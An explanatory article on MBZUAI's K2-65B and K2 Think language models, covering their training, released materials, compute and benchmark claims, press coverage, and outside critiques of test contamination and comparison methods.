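# Eric Xing and MBZUAI's K2-65B and K2 Think models

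## Eric Xing, MBZUAI and the first K2 model

K2 is a series of large language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university in Abu Dhabi. Eric Xing, a machine-learning researcher, has been MBZUAI's president since January 2021 and is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He co-founded Petuum, an AI company that helped build the first K2 model. Xing speaks for the series as head of the university, and he is last author, usually the senior researcher's place, on both the first model's technical report and the November 2026 paper on the newest models. The series is named after the mountain and is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

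A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Training on general text produces a base model, which developers then train further for a particular use, such as chat. A reasoning model is trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

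MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models builds the K2 models. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the institute's founding to May 2025 and places its work in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, although the institute's name already appears in MBZUAI's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024). LLM360, a research initiative, wrote the standard of openness that the series follows and has since moved its model pages to the institute's account. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, launched K2 Think with the university. Cerebras, an American maker of very large AI chips, provides the hardware for K2 Think's public website. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds above 2,000 tokens per second there. Cerebras had earlier worked with MBZUAI and G42's subsidiary Core42 on Jais, an Arabic model. MBZUAI, Petuum and LLM360 developed K2-65B using Nvidia chips.

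The university and LLM360 announced K2-65B at the end of May 2024. On 9 September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters. K2-V2, a new base model that the institute trained from scratch, came out in December 2025 with a paper, *K2-V2* (2025). K2 Think V2 followed in January 2026, and the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* entry lists a version of K2-V2 as its starting point. K2 Horizon, released on 3 September 2026, is a set of six models. *K2-Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives their sizes as 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

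### How the team trained K2-65B

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe the training at length in *LLM360 K2*, where they call the base model K2 Diamond. They adopted the design of LLaMA-65B, which Meta had released in February 2023, with few changes, and trained the model on 480 Nvidia A100 processors in Nvidia's cloud. The training text came from public collections. Filtered web pages made up 47 percent of it, and most of the rest was scientific papers, books, legal documents, program code and Wikipedia, which the team included six times.

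Training had two stages. The first covered nearly all the text, in passages of 2,048 tokens. The second used only 69.3 billion tokens, but it lengthened the passages to 8,192 tokens and raised the share of mathematics from 1 to 40 percent and of code from about 10 to 30 percent. Liu and colleagues give 1.4 trillion tokens as both the total and the size of the first stage, which cannot both be exact. In a table in LLM360's *K2*, an early version of the model card (the page that accompanies the download), the first-stage sources add up to 1.3 trillion tokens, so the two stages total about 1.37 trillion.

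Hardware failed almost every week, and a single broken processor stopped the whole job. The team therefore often saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, making 380 in all.

Checkpoints also let the team recover from two long spikes in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token and should fall slowly during training. Most loss spikes did K2-65B little harm, because the training software caps the size of any one update. Spikes of more than 100 steps were destructive because some updates in the middle of them were small enough to fall below the cap and be applied in full. The first began after checkpoint 160 and ran for about 34 checkpoints before the team went back to 160 and started again. The second began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight checkpoints, according to LLM360's notes on the spikes.

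The team also made K2 Chat from the base model. Safety training raised its average share of safe responses across 17 tests from 51.5 to 77.5 percent. Even after this training, it responded safely to only 63.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

### What the team released

Meta let anyone download the parameters, or weights, of its 2023 model Llama 2, but withheld the training data and most details of the training. Such a model is called open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Liu and colleagues compare models on seven kinds of training material, such as code, data and the order of the data. They list one of the seven as released for Llama 2, the training configuration, and all seven for K2-65B.

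The release included 140 of the 380 checkpoints. Each is more than 100 gigabytes, so the team uploaded only a third of those from the first stage. The release also included the exact sequence of the training data, cut into chunks that match the checkpoints, along with the logs and the model's raw answers to test questions. LLM360 added checkpoints from both failed stretches, each paired with the corresponding normal checkpoint from the restarted run. Some of this material arrived late. In the early model card, LLM360 listed the training code as to be determined and promised the data sequence "soon".

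Outside researchers can use this material to find out when a model acquired a skill and which text it was training on at the time. The developers tested 120 successive checkpoints on all 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic word problems. The overall score rose almost in a straight line, but results on individual questions were less steady. All 20 checkpoints in the third of six equal blocks solved a question about a bet over how many oranges a man eats, but only one of the last 20 did. Liu and colleagues looked for a common error behind such losses, found none, and called their analysis preliminary. Other researchers could now examine the chunks of text used between those checkpoints, or resume training from a middle checkpoint with different data and see whether the model keeps the skill. The paired spike checkpoints allow the same sort of comparison for failed training.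 Researchers can also search the data for test questions, a check for contamination that nobody outside Meta can run on Llama 2.

Few university groups have the computing power to repeat the whole run. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that training their 70-billion-parameter model took 1.72 million processor-hours on the same type of chip. Based on the compute ratio worked out below, K2-65B would have needed about 1.1 million processor-hours, or a little over three months on 480 processors.

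MBZUAI later overstated how new K2-65B was when it called the model "the world's first fully reproducible open-source foundation model" in its K2 Think announcement. Liu and colleagues give full marks to several earlier models in their own table, beginning with GPT-J in May 2021. In the report, they claim only that K2-65B was the first fully open model of its size. That holds only if larger models are excluded, because BLOOM, a 2022 model that also has full marks in the table, has 176 billion parameters.

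### The claim of 35 percent less compute

LLM360 and MBZUAI both advertised K2-65B as needing 35 percent less compute than Llama 2 70B. The figure follows from a standard estimate, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives in this form:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 counts arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) sets out, which makes six. Touvron and colleagues confirm the figures for Llama 2: 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The sums are then:

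- K2-65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations
- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The ratio is 0.65, so the claim is arithmetically correct. Most of the saving comes from training on 30 percent fewer tokens, and the rest from having 7 percent fewer parameters. The formula leaves out attention, the computation that relates tokens to one another and grows with passage length. Including it would add about 4 percent to K2-65B's total and nearly 8 percent to that of Llama 2, which trained on longer passages, so the ratio would change little.

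The discarded training matters more, because the two failed stretches came to some 42 checkpoints, or about 150 billion tokens, that the headline figure omits. Including them reduces the saving to about 28 percent. Omitting them doesn't make the claim false, since leaving out abandoned runs is normal practice and the Llama 2 figure omits any that Meta had. But it is a reason to be careful with MBZUAI's version, "35% fewer resources", and with the Middle East AI News headline, *Powerful open-source K2-65B LLM costs 35% less to train*. The formula counts only operations in the successful run, while money and electricity also depend on prices, hardware efficiency and how often things break.

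| Model | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Average score in the K2 team's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | over 15 trillion | over 6.3 × 10²⁴ | not tested as a base model |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 57.20 |

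LLaMA-65B is arguably a more useful comparison, though the announcements left it out. It is the same size as K2-65B, has nearly the same design and was trained on the same amount of text, but it scored more than three points lower. K2-65B's better data and second training stage are the most likely reasons.

### Did K2-65B outperform Llama 2?

The developers sometimes described K2-65B as matching Llama 2 and sometimes as outperforming it. In the early model card, LLM360 called their performance "comparable". LLM360's *Introducing K2-65B* (2024), the announcement of 29 May, presented it as the first fully reproducible model "to outperform Llama 2 70B", but then described its reasoning as "on par". A day later, MBZUAI said it surpassed Llama 2 in mathematics, coding and medicine. In their abstract of January 2025, Liu and colleagues used the word "rivals". The current card for LLM360's *K2*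 uses "outperforming" in its title and "in line with" further down. The sample instructions for the model in LLM360's *K2 Chat* include the sentence "You outperform all fully open source models and Llama 2 70B."

"Rivals" is the word that best describes how K2-65B's scores compare with Llama 2's. In Liu and colleagues' tests, K2-65B averages 57.20 and Llama 2 averages 57.11. Llama 2 is ahead on 13 of the 21 individual scores, including both mathematics tests and one of the three medical tests, MedQA. Yet Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that K2-65B wins on MedQA and shows "superior mathematical reasoning". K2-65B's clear advantage is in code.

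That advantage is also counted twice, because the 21 scores come from 19 tests, with two scores for each of the two coding tests. One is pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single attempt, and the other is pass@10, which allows ten. If each coding test counts only once, Llama 2 takes the lead, by 58.6 to 58.0 with the pass@1 scores and by 60.4 to 60.2 with the pass@10 scores. K2-65B's results on one of the coding tests were also unstable, with the final checkpoint scoring ten points below the best one from earlier in training. These differences are too small to rank either model above the other.

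MBZUAI also described K2-65B as "competitive" with OpenAI's GPT-4 in mathematical and logical reasoning, but the published scores do not support this claim. K2-65B answered 50.2 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly and K2 Chat 60.7 percent, compared with the 92.0 percent that Touvron and colleagues cite for GPT-4. The test settings differed slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. On the hardest level of a competition-mathematics test, K2-65B scored 2 percent, according to its model card.

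Llama 2 was no longer Meta's best model by then, either. Meta (2024) released Llama 3 70B on 18 April 2024, six weeks before the K2-65B announcement, and called it a "major leap over Llama 2". In the K2 team's own tests of the chat versions, Llama 3 scored 91.2 percent on GSM8K against K2 Chat's 60.7, and 78.6 against 63.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Middle East AI News was therefore wrong to report that K2-65B's performance "compares to Llama 3". Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute to train Llama 3. Llama 2 was a sensible target for a team planning its training run before Llama 3 existed, but by launch day a developer who only wanted the best free model of this size had a better option in Llama 3. K2-65B was distinctive mainly for the record its developers published of how it was made. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that open-weight models such as Llama 3 already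 performed better, and argued that publishing K2-65B therefore added no new risk.

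## The case for K2 Think: matching larger systems with 32 billion parameters

K2-65B had roughly matched a ten-month-old model of about its own size. Fifteen months later, MBZUAI made a far bigger claim for K2 Think, writing in the launch announcement that it "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". The developers argue that a modest base model can match much larger ones if a team trains it well to reason and then gives it more computation for each question. Cheng and colleagues present the system as six components: two phases of training, two procedures that run when a question arrives, and two ways of generating text faster.

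### Training

The team built K2 Think from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model of that size is small enough for quick experiments and for the hardware that researchers and consumers use. Alibaba had not tuned the base model for reasoning, so the team could attribute any gains to their own recipe, which they planned to reuse on MBZUAI's in-house models.

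The first phase was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token. The examples came from AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, an existing public dataset of problems in mathematics, code, science and general chat, with long written-out reasoning. Scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose steeply in the first third of training, then mostly levelled off at about 79 percent for the 2024 edition and 72 percent for 2025. With 128 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model solved about 93 percent of the AIME 2024 questions at least once, which the team took as a sign that further training could still improve it.

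The second phase was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The team used nearly 92,000 problems with answers that a program can check. These came from Guru, a dataset of mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table problems that several of the same researchers had built. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and favors the answers that score above the group's average.

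Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model by only about 5 percent on AIME 2024. When the team applied the same training directly to Qwen2.5-32B, that model improved by nearly 40 percent but still finished well behind the fine-tuned one. Cheng and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model less able to explore other ways of reasoning. The released model may have gained more than 5 percent, since it scored 86.26 on AIME 2024, about seven points above where fine-tuning had levelled off.

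The K2 Think team also tried limiting the length of answers early in reinforcement learning and raising the limit later, which had saved other groups computing time. They set the limit at 16,000 tokens and then 32,000, the maximum in the fine-tuning data, but the result was worse than the fine-tuned model they had started with. They didn't test limits above 32,000. Building on their earlier work with Guru, they also concluded that a model improves at logic and simulation only if its reinforcement learning includes such problems, while mathematics, code and science benefit from a wider range of training.

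### From question to answer

The public K2 Think system includes more than the downloadable model. The sample question in the model card, "what is the next prime number after 2600?", can illustrate the system's steps.

The question first goes to an outside model, an ordinary language model. The team instructs it to pick out the key concepts and outline a plan without solving the problem or writing out any reasoning. For this question, the plan might be to go through the odd numbers above 2600 and divide each by every prime up to its square root.

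K2 Think then receives the question and the plan and answers three times. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. Two might be 2609, which is correct, while the third is 2603 because the model failed to find that 2603 is 19 × 137.

Finally, an outside model compares two of the three answers, then compares the one it judges better with the third. The user receives the winner. This procedure, called best-of-3, can recover from a bad attempt, but only if at least one answer is right and the outside model picks it, which it must do without an answer key.

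The team chose this design after trying many others. Testing more than 30 system prompts and changing how randomly the model chooses its tokens made almost no difference. Mixture of agents, which combines the work of several models, did slightly better than best-of-3 but needed much more computation.

The full system also gave shorter answers than the trained model alone, by 2 to 12 percent on the six tests reported. On the hardest mathematics test, the average fell from 34,042 tokens to 30,050. Cheng and colleagues credit the planning step, which is plausible, but the full system also uses best-of-3, so some of the reduction could come from the judge if it tends to pick shorter answers.

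### Speed

Long reasoning is slow to produce. Cheng and colleagues give 200 tokens per second as typical for Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors, and at that speed a 32,000-token answer takes 160 seconds. K2 Think reaches about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, which reduces the time to about 16 seconds.

Much of the difference comes from memory. To produce each token, a processor has to read the model's parameters, which conventional chips store in separate memory. At two bytes each, a common format, 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes. Nvidia's newer B200 can read 8 terabytes per second, so a single chip could read them all at most 125 times a second. A Cerebras chip, which is the size of a silicon wafer, holds the parameters in its own memory and can read them more than 3,000 times faster.

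The other component, speculative decoding, reduces how often the large model has to run. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes about as long as producing a single token. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and then the small model drafts again. In its standard form, the method doesn't lower the quality of the text, because the large model accepts or supplies every token in the output.

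Speed matters more for K2 Think than for a system that answers once, because the judge can't finish until the slowest of the three answers is complete, and the planning step adds more delay. But the tenfold speedup comes mostly from the hardware, which would help other models too.

### Mathematics results

The developers base their main claim on four sets of competition problems. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) have 30 questions each. Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 olympiad problems from the two hardest levels of a larger collection. The developers ran every test 16 times and averaged the results. They ran the competing models themselves, locally or through paid access, with the same limit of 64,000 tokens per answer.

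They then combined the four scores into a micro-average, the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions. For K2 Think this is:

(30 × 90.83 + 30 × 81.24 + 30 × 73.75 + 173 × 60.73) ÷ 263 = 67.99

The table gives the published scores, in percent, for K2 Think and seven of the eleven models the team compared it with. Those above o3 are open-weight, and the last three are proprietary models from OpenAI and Google.

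| Model | Math micro-average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 67.99 | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 | 63.97 | 71.08 |
| Nvidia OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.78 | 87.09 | 82.71 | 67.29 | 58.88 | 57.79 | 74.98 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS 120B | 67.20 | 89.58 | 84.59 | 81.88 | 57.76 | 74.53 | 77.04 |
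| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | 62.99 | 86.68 | 75.43 | 61.88 | 56.91 | 56.64 | 65.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.43 | 91.87 | 82.49 | 83.54 | 53.22 | 66.59 | 79.46 |
| OpenAI o3 | 68.68 | 92.26 | 86.58 | 80.80 | 59.39 | 73.30 | 81.30 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.82 | 87.24 | 85.75 | 74.18 | 69.36 | 58.24 | 84.51 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 80.21 | 94.78 | 92.15 | 91.79 | 73.61 | 82.68 | 85.96 |

On these figures, K2 Think has the highest micro-average of any open-weight model tested. It scores above DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and just below o3. Its lead over GPT-OSS 120B is equivalent to about two questions out of 263, and its lead over DeepSeek V3.1 to about nine. It trails GPT-5 by about 32 questions.

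The lead depends on Omni-MATH-HARD, which supplies about two-thirds of the questions. On that test, K2 Think beats every other open-weight model, as well as o3. Among the open-weight models, it comes second on AIME 2024, fourth on AIME 2025 and third on HMMT 2025. MBZUAI's statement that it led "all open-source models in math performance" across the four tests is therefore true of the combined score but not of every test. Researchers at ETH Zurich later disputed the comparison.

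### Code and science results

K2 Think is less impressive outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it came seventh of the twelve models tested. Cheng and colleagues write that it significantly outperformed the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, which they say scored 42.20, but that is the score of another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.22, more than nine points ahead of K2 Think.

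K2 Think did better on SciCode, which turns scientific research problems into programming tasks. It solved 12.0 percent of the full problems, more than any other open-weight model tested and slightly more than o3. But all twelve models scored between 4.8 and 15.4 percent, and the test has only 65 problems, so small differences mean little.

On GPQA-Diamond, 198 expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, K2 Think trails DeepSeek V3.1 by eight points and GPT-OSS 120B by six. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad and very difficult test by specialists, it scores 9.95 percent against 18.58 for GPT-OSS 120B. These scores support describing K2 Think as strong at mathematics and average among its rivals elsewhere, which is narrower than Cheng and colleagues' description of the system as "versatile".

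### How much comes from the trained model?

The team also measured what planning and best-of-3 contribute, separately and together. The last column applies the same micro-average formula to each row.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | Micro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 86.26 | 77.72 | 66.46 | 56.74 | 63.6 |
| With planning | 85.21 | 81.04 | 71.87 | 58.97 | 66.0 |
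| With best-of-3 | 90.77 | 81.22 | 71.16 | 59.47 | 66.9 |
| Full system | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 | 68.0 |

Together, the two procedures raise the scores by 3.5 to 7.3 points, a wider range than the "4-6 percentage points" Cheng and colleagues state. Best-of-3 helps more overall. Planning helps slightly more on HMMT 2025 but lowers the score on AIME 2024. Their benefits overlap. On AIME 2025, either one alone adds more than three points, and using both adds almost nothing further.

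The first row shows that, without outside help, the 32-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size, and beats DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model R1 by more than eight points. But it scores lower than GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, the two models that the developers most often said K2 Think had matched. It also scores lower than Nvidia's Nemotron, which has the same number of parameters and comes from the same Qwen2.5 family. The claim to have overtaken the leading open-weight models therefore applies only to the whole system, including its outside planner and judge.

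On the model card, Cheng and colleagues list the full system's scores, including 90.83 and 81.24, as "pass@1", or single-attempt, results, although the download contains only the trained model. Someone who runs that model in the ordinary way should expect about 78 percent on AIME 2025, not 81.

### The claims at launch

The strongest wording came before the release. *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifa’s contribution to advancing science and technology* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025) called K2 Think the "world's most advanced open-source reasoning model" when it announced on 7 September that the UAE's president had endorsed the launch. Two days later, MBZUAI called it "a leading open-source system", which is easier to defend.

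MBZUAI kept the "20X larger" comparison, which is roughly right for DeepSeek V3.1, a model with 21 times as many parameters as K2 Think. The performance claim holds for the mathematics micro-average but not for LiveCodeBench or GPQA-Diamond, and the announcement doesn't limit it to mathematics. The size comparison also counts total parameters. DeepSeek V3.1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so the difference in computing per token is much smaller than 20 to 1.

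Xing was more careful at first. In The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system*, he said that K2 Think was "on par" with larger systems in mathematical reasoning and had equalled DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS in internal tests. The published micro-averages support that. But he went further, calling the system "as good as, if not better than, the best of its kind" from companies such as OpenAI. If that includes proprietary models, his own team's results contradict it, since GPT-5 scored 12 points higher.

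Xing also told The National that a smaller model is faster and much less expensive to run. A smaller model of the same design is cheaper per token, but K2 Think writes three answers to each question. If the two it discards are about as long as the one it keeps, an Omni-MATH-HARD question takes some 90,000 tokens, not counting the planner and the judge. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 24,841 tokens on the same test, and GPT-OSS 120B averaged 35,021. The published results don't settle whether K2 Think is cheaper per correct answer. In his other remark on cost, Xing said "You use 10,000 GPUs, I use 1,000" without specifying which models or tasks he was comparing. Any comparison of training costs would also have to include what Alibaba spent on the base model.

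Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in MBZUAI's announcement that K2 Think had moved AI reasoning from "bigger is better" to "smarter is better". Xing told Wired that it was "a technical innovation or, in my opinion, a disruption". The results show that in mathematics, further training and extra computation per question can make up for much of a model's smaller size. "Disruption" is harder to justify, because the system mostly combines existing methods. Cheng and colleagues describe the novelty as the combination of planning with best-of-3.

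### Press coverage

Reporters differed mainly in how clearly they attributed the claims. Middle East AI News' *K2 Think 32B rivals reasoning models 20 times its size* stated the comparison as fact in its headline but credited it to the university's own tests. Salian's Gulf Business article, *MBZUAI, G42 launch open-source AI reasoning system K2 Think*, also attributed the 20-times figure, but opened by stating as fact that the system performed on par with the most powerful reasoning models. In *The UAE Just Dropped a Small But Powerful AI Model*, published on the technology site Built In, Urwin (2025) wrote without attribution that K2 Think "rivals larger systems at lower cost".

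Davies (2025), writing for Euronews in *UAE launches new low-cost AI model, challenging OpenAI and DeepSeek*, attributed the claim of parity to the researchers and reported that K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Neither MBZUAI's announcement nor The National's article mentioned this, although Xing spoke of "home-grown technology" in The National. Davies also quoted Hector Liu, the director of the Institute of Foundation Models, who had told CNBC that the team treated K2 Think "more like a system than just a model". Liu's description is more useful for interpreting the scores than most of the launch publicity.

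The National noted that the tests were internal and that the university did not claim to match the strongest systems in every field. But it gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as examples of the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although the K2 Think team had already tested its model against GPT-5. The National, Davies and Middle East AI News quoted no outside researchers.

The Abu Dhabi daily Aletihad did seek outside opinions. In *K2 Think launch reflects UAE's commitment to responsible AI development, innovation*, Ibrahim (2025) quoted four commentators from consulting, investment and technology, none of whom reported having tested the system. One of them, Annette Doms of Venture AI Germany, suggested that such models often learn from reward models that critique each step of their reasoning. K2 Think's reinforcement learning instead rewarded answers that a program could verify. Ibrahim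 also repeated the phrase "the world's most advanced open-source reasoning model" without attribution. Journalists writing on launch day had little chance to check this claim because the team published the technical report that same day.

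## Whether the evidence supports the performance claims

The claim that K2 Think matches much larger models rests on small margins, such as its two-question lead over GPT-OSS 120B in mathematics. In September 2025, soon after the launch, researchers at ETH Zurich's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) argued in a blog post, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*, that the comparison was invalid. They objected to K2 Think's training data, the outside help it received, how its developers ran rival models, and the average score.

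### Test questions in the training data

The most serious objection is contamination. The lab found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD problems in K2 Think's training data. Both phases of training used the answers as well as the questions, so the model may have memorized those answers, and its score no longer shows how well it solves new problems.

Cheng and colleagues don't report separate scores for the leaked and unleaked problems, so the size of the effect is unknown. If training on the 87 leaked problems gave K2 Think three extra correct answers, its lead over GPT-OSS 120B would disappear, and ten would erase its lead over DeepSeek V3.1.

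The best reply is that rival models may have seen the problems too. The full collection came from the internet, and *Omni-MATH* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports some leakage in most of the models tested. In the worst case, an Alibaba mathematics model correctly predicted five-token sequences from 31 problems, or 0.7 percent of the collection. That is far below half, but the two figures measure different things, because a model can train on a problem without being able to recite it. The paper also reports that the leaked problems most models solved were easier than the leaked problems as a whole, which suggests that exposure alone doesn't make a hard olympiad problem easy.

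The team's own scores give mixed evidence on whether leakage greatly inflated K2 Think's result. If it did, the trained model should do unusually well on Omni-MATH-HARD compared with the other three contests. The comparison with DeepSeek V3.1 fits this pattern, since the trained model leads by more than three points on Omni-MATH-HARD but trails by nine on the other contests. The comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron does not, since the trained model trails by about two points both on Omni-MATH-HARD and on the average of the others. Nemotron may have trained on some of the same problems, which would explain both results, but the published scores can't confirm that.

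The lab also found about 22 percent of the LiveCodeBench sample in the training data. This matters less, since the developers' main claim was about mathematics.

### Three attempts against one

K2 Think's scores come from the full system, which uses an outside planner, three attempts and an outside judge, while each rival answered once without help. In the developers' defense, a system can reasonably use whatever improves its answers, and they described the procedure openly, published the trained model's scores without it, and offered the public the whole system on their website.

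The claim about size is the problem, because the figure of 32 billion parameters leaves out the planner and the judge, which are also language models. Cheng and colleagues do not name these models or give their sizes, so readers cannot work out from the paper how large the tested system was. Competing models could also use a planner and a judge, so a fair comparison would give this help to every model or to none. The published scores allow only a comparison without it, in which K2 Think trails Nemotron, a model of the same size, by about six questions.

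### How the team ran the rivals

According to the lab, the K2 Think team ran the GPT-OSS models at medium reasoning effort, a setting that makes them reason less before answering. Cheng and colleagues label OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 "High" in their results but give the GPT-OSS models no label. The lab also objected that the team used old versions of some rival models. For example, the team tested the original DeepSeek R1 and left out the updated R1-0528, saying that the update performed about as well as V3.1.

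Some scores also looked too low. The team recorded 58.14 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on AIME 2025, whereas Alibaba had reported 70.90. Companies have reasons to publish flattering numbers, and the K2 Think team did test every model at the same temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. But the team had already settled on that temperature, 1.0, for K2 Think, so it may not have been neutral. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, uses the temperature that each developer recommends, or 0.6 for reasoning models without a recommendation, according to its methodology.

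Qwen3-30B's missing 13 points don't affect the ranking, since even a score of 70.90 would leave it ten points below K2 Think. They are mainly a sign that the setup suited some models badly. The effort setting could change whether GPT-OSS 120B beats K2 Think, because just over one more point on Omni-MATH-HARD would put it ahead on the team's own average.

By the third version of the paper, the team had changed some of the stated test sizes but none of the scores. They did not answer the lab's objections in that version.

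### A different average

The lab also objected that Omni-MATH-HARD dominates the micro-average. There is a good argument for letting the longest test count most. In a contest with 30 questions, each one is worth 3.3 points, and repeating the contest 16 times evens out random variation in the model's answers but not the luck of which questions the organizers chose. However, half of Omni-MATH-HARD was in the training data. Without that overlap, it would be what Cheng and colleagues call it, "perhaps the most compelling" of the tests.

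The table compares the micro-average with two alternatives. All the figures can be calculated from the team's published scores, but the team reported only the first column, and did not report it for the trained model alone.

| Model | Micro-average | Four tests weighted equally | Without Omni-MATH-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 68.0 | 76.6 | 81.9 |
| K2 Think, trained model alone | 63.6 | 71.8 | 76.8 |
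| Nvidia Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | 63.0 | 70.2 | 74.7 |

When each test counts equally, K2 Think drops from first to third among the open-weight models, though the gaps are still small, at one or two points. Without the contaminated test, it trails GPT-OSS 120B by about three and a half points and DeepSeek V3.1 by four, even though it had three attempts and the others had one. The trained model alone stays slightly ahead of Qwen3-235B whichever average is used, at least for the version and settings that the team tested.

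### The lab's own test

The SRI Lab runs MathArena, which tests models on recent competition problems. The K2 Think team took the HMMT 2025 questions for its own evaluation from MathArena. When the lab ran K2 Think on MathArena, the model scored well below GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and below even the smaller GPT-OSS 20B.

The last result is the most surprising, and the team's figures only partly support it. GPT-OSS 20B beat K2 Think's trained model on HMMT 2025, 69.4 to 66.5, but K2 Think led on AIME 2025, 77.7 to 74.6, and by more than nine points on AIME 2024. Different effort settings for GPT-OSS could account for much of the disagreement. The lab's result is strong evidence against the claim that 32 billion parameters were enough to match the two larger models, but it has little bearing on the full system on the public website, which also has the planner and judge.

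### What an answer costs to compute

Xing had said that a smaller model was much less expensive to run. But the work behind an answer depends on a model's active parameters, those it uses for each token, rather than on its total size. A rough estimate is:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

GPT-OSS 120B has 5.1 billion active parameters and DeepSeek V3.1 has 37 billion. K2 Think is dense, so all 32 billion of its parameters are active. The table applies the formula to AIME 2025, using the average answer lengths Cheng and colleagues report and assuming that K2 Think's two discarded answers are as long as the one it keeps.

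| System | Active parameters | Tokens per question | Operations per question (trillions) | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, three answers | 32 billion | 72,798 | 4,660 | 81.24 |
| K2 Think, trained model, one answer | 32 billion | 25,262 | 1,620 | 77.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 34,541 | 1,520 | 75.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37 billion | 15,143 | 1,120 | 82.49 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.1 billion | 19,151 | 195 | 84.59 |

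K2 Think uses roughly 24 times as much computation per question as GPT-OSS 120B and about four times as much as DeepSeek V3.1, yet scores lower than both. Even a single answer from the trained model takes about eight times as much computation as one from GPT-OSS 120B. These estimates exclude attention computation for every model, as well as K2 Think's planner and judge, which would add to its total. Running GPT-OSS at higher effort would lengthen its answers and narrow the gap, but they would have to be 24 times as long to close it.

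A small total size saves memory, which often determines whether someone can run a model at all. K2 Think takes up 64 gigabytes, against more than 1,300 for DeepSeek V3.1 at the same two bytes per parameter. It is also smaller than GPT-OSS 120B at equal precision, but OpenAI distributes that model in a compressed format of about four bits per parameter, which makes it roughly the same size as K2 Think. Prices also depend on hardware and on how many users share it, so the operation count alone doesn't determine them. Still, the count doesn't support the idea that K2 Think was the cheap option among the models it was compared with.

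The K2 team's later work shows the same distinction. In Liu and colleagues' K2 Horizon series, the largest model occupies 706 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) but reads only 47 GiB of parameters to produce a token. The dense 32-billion-parameter model occupies 65 GiB and reads 62 GiB. The team also trained a 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the same data as the dense one. It has about a seventh as many active parameters as the dense model and scores within a few points of it on every test the team reports.

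### K2 Think V2

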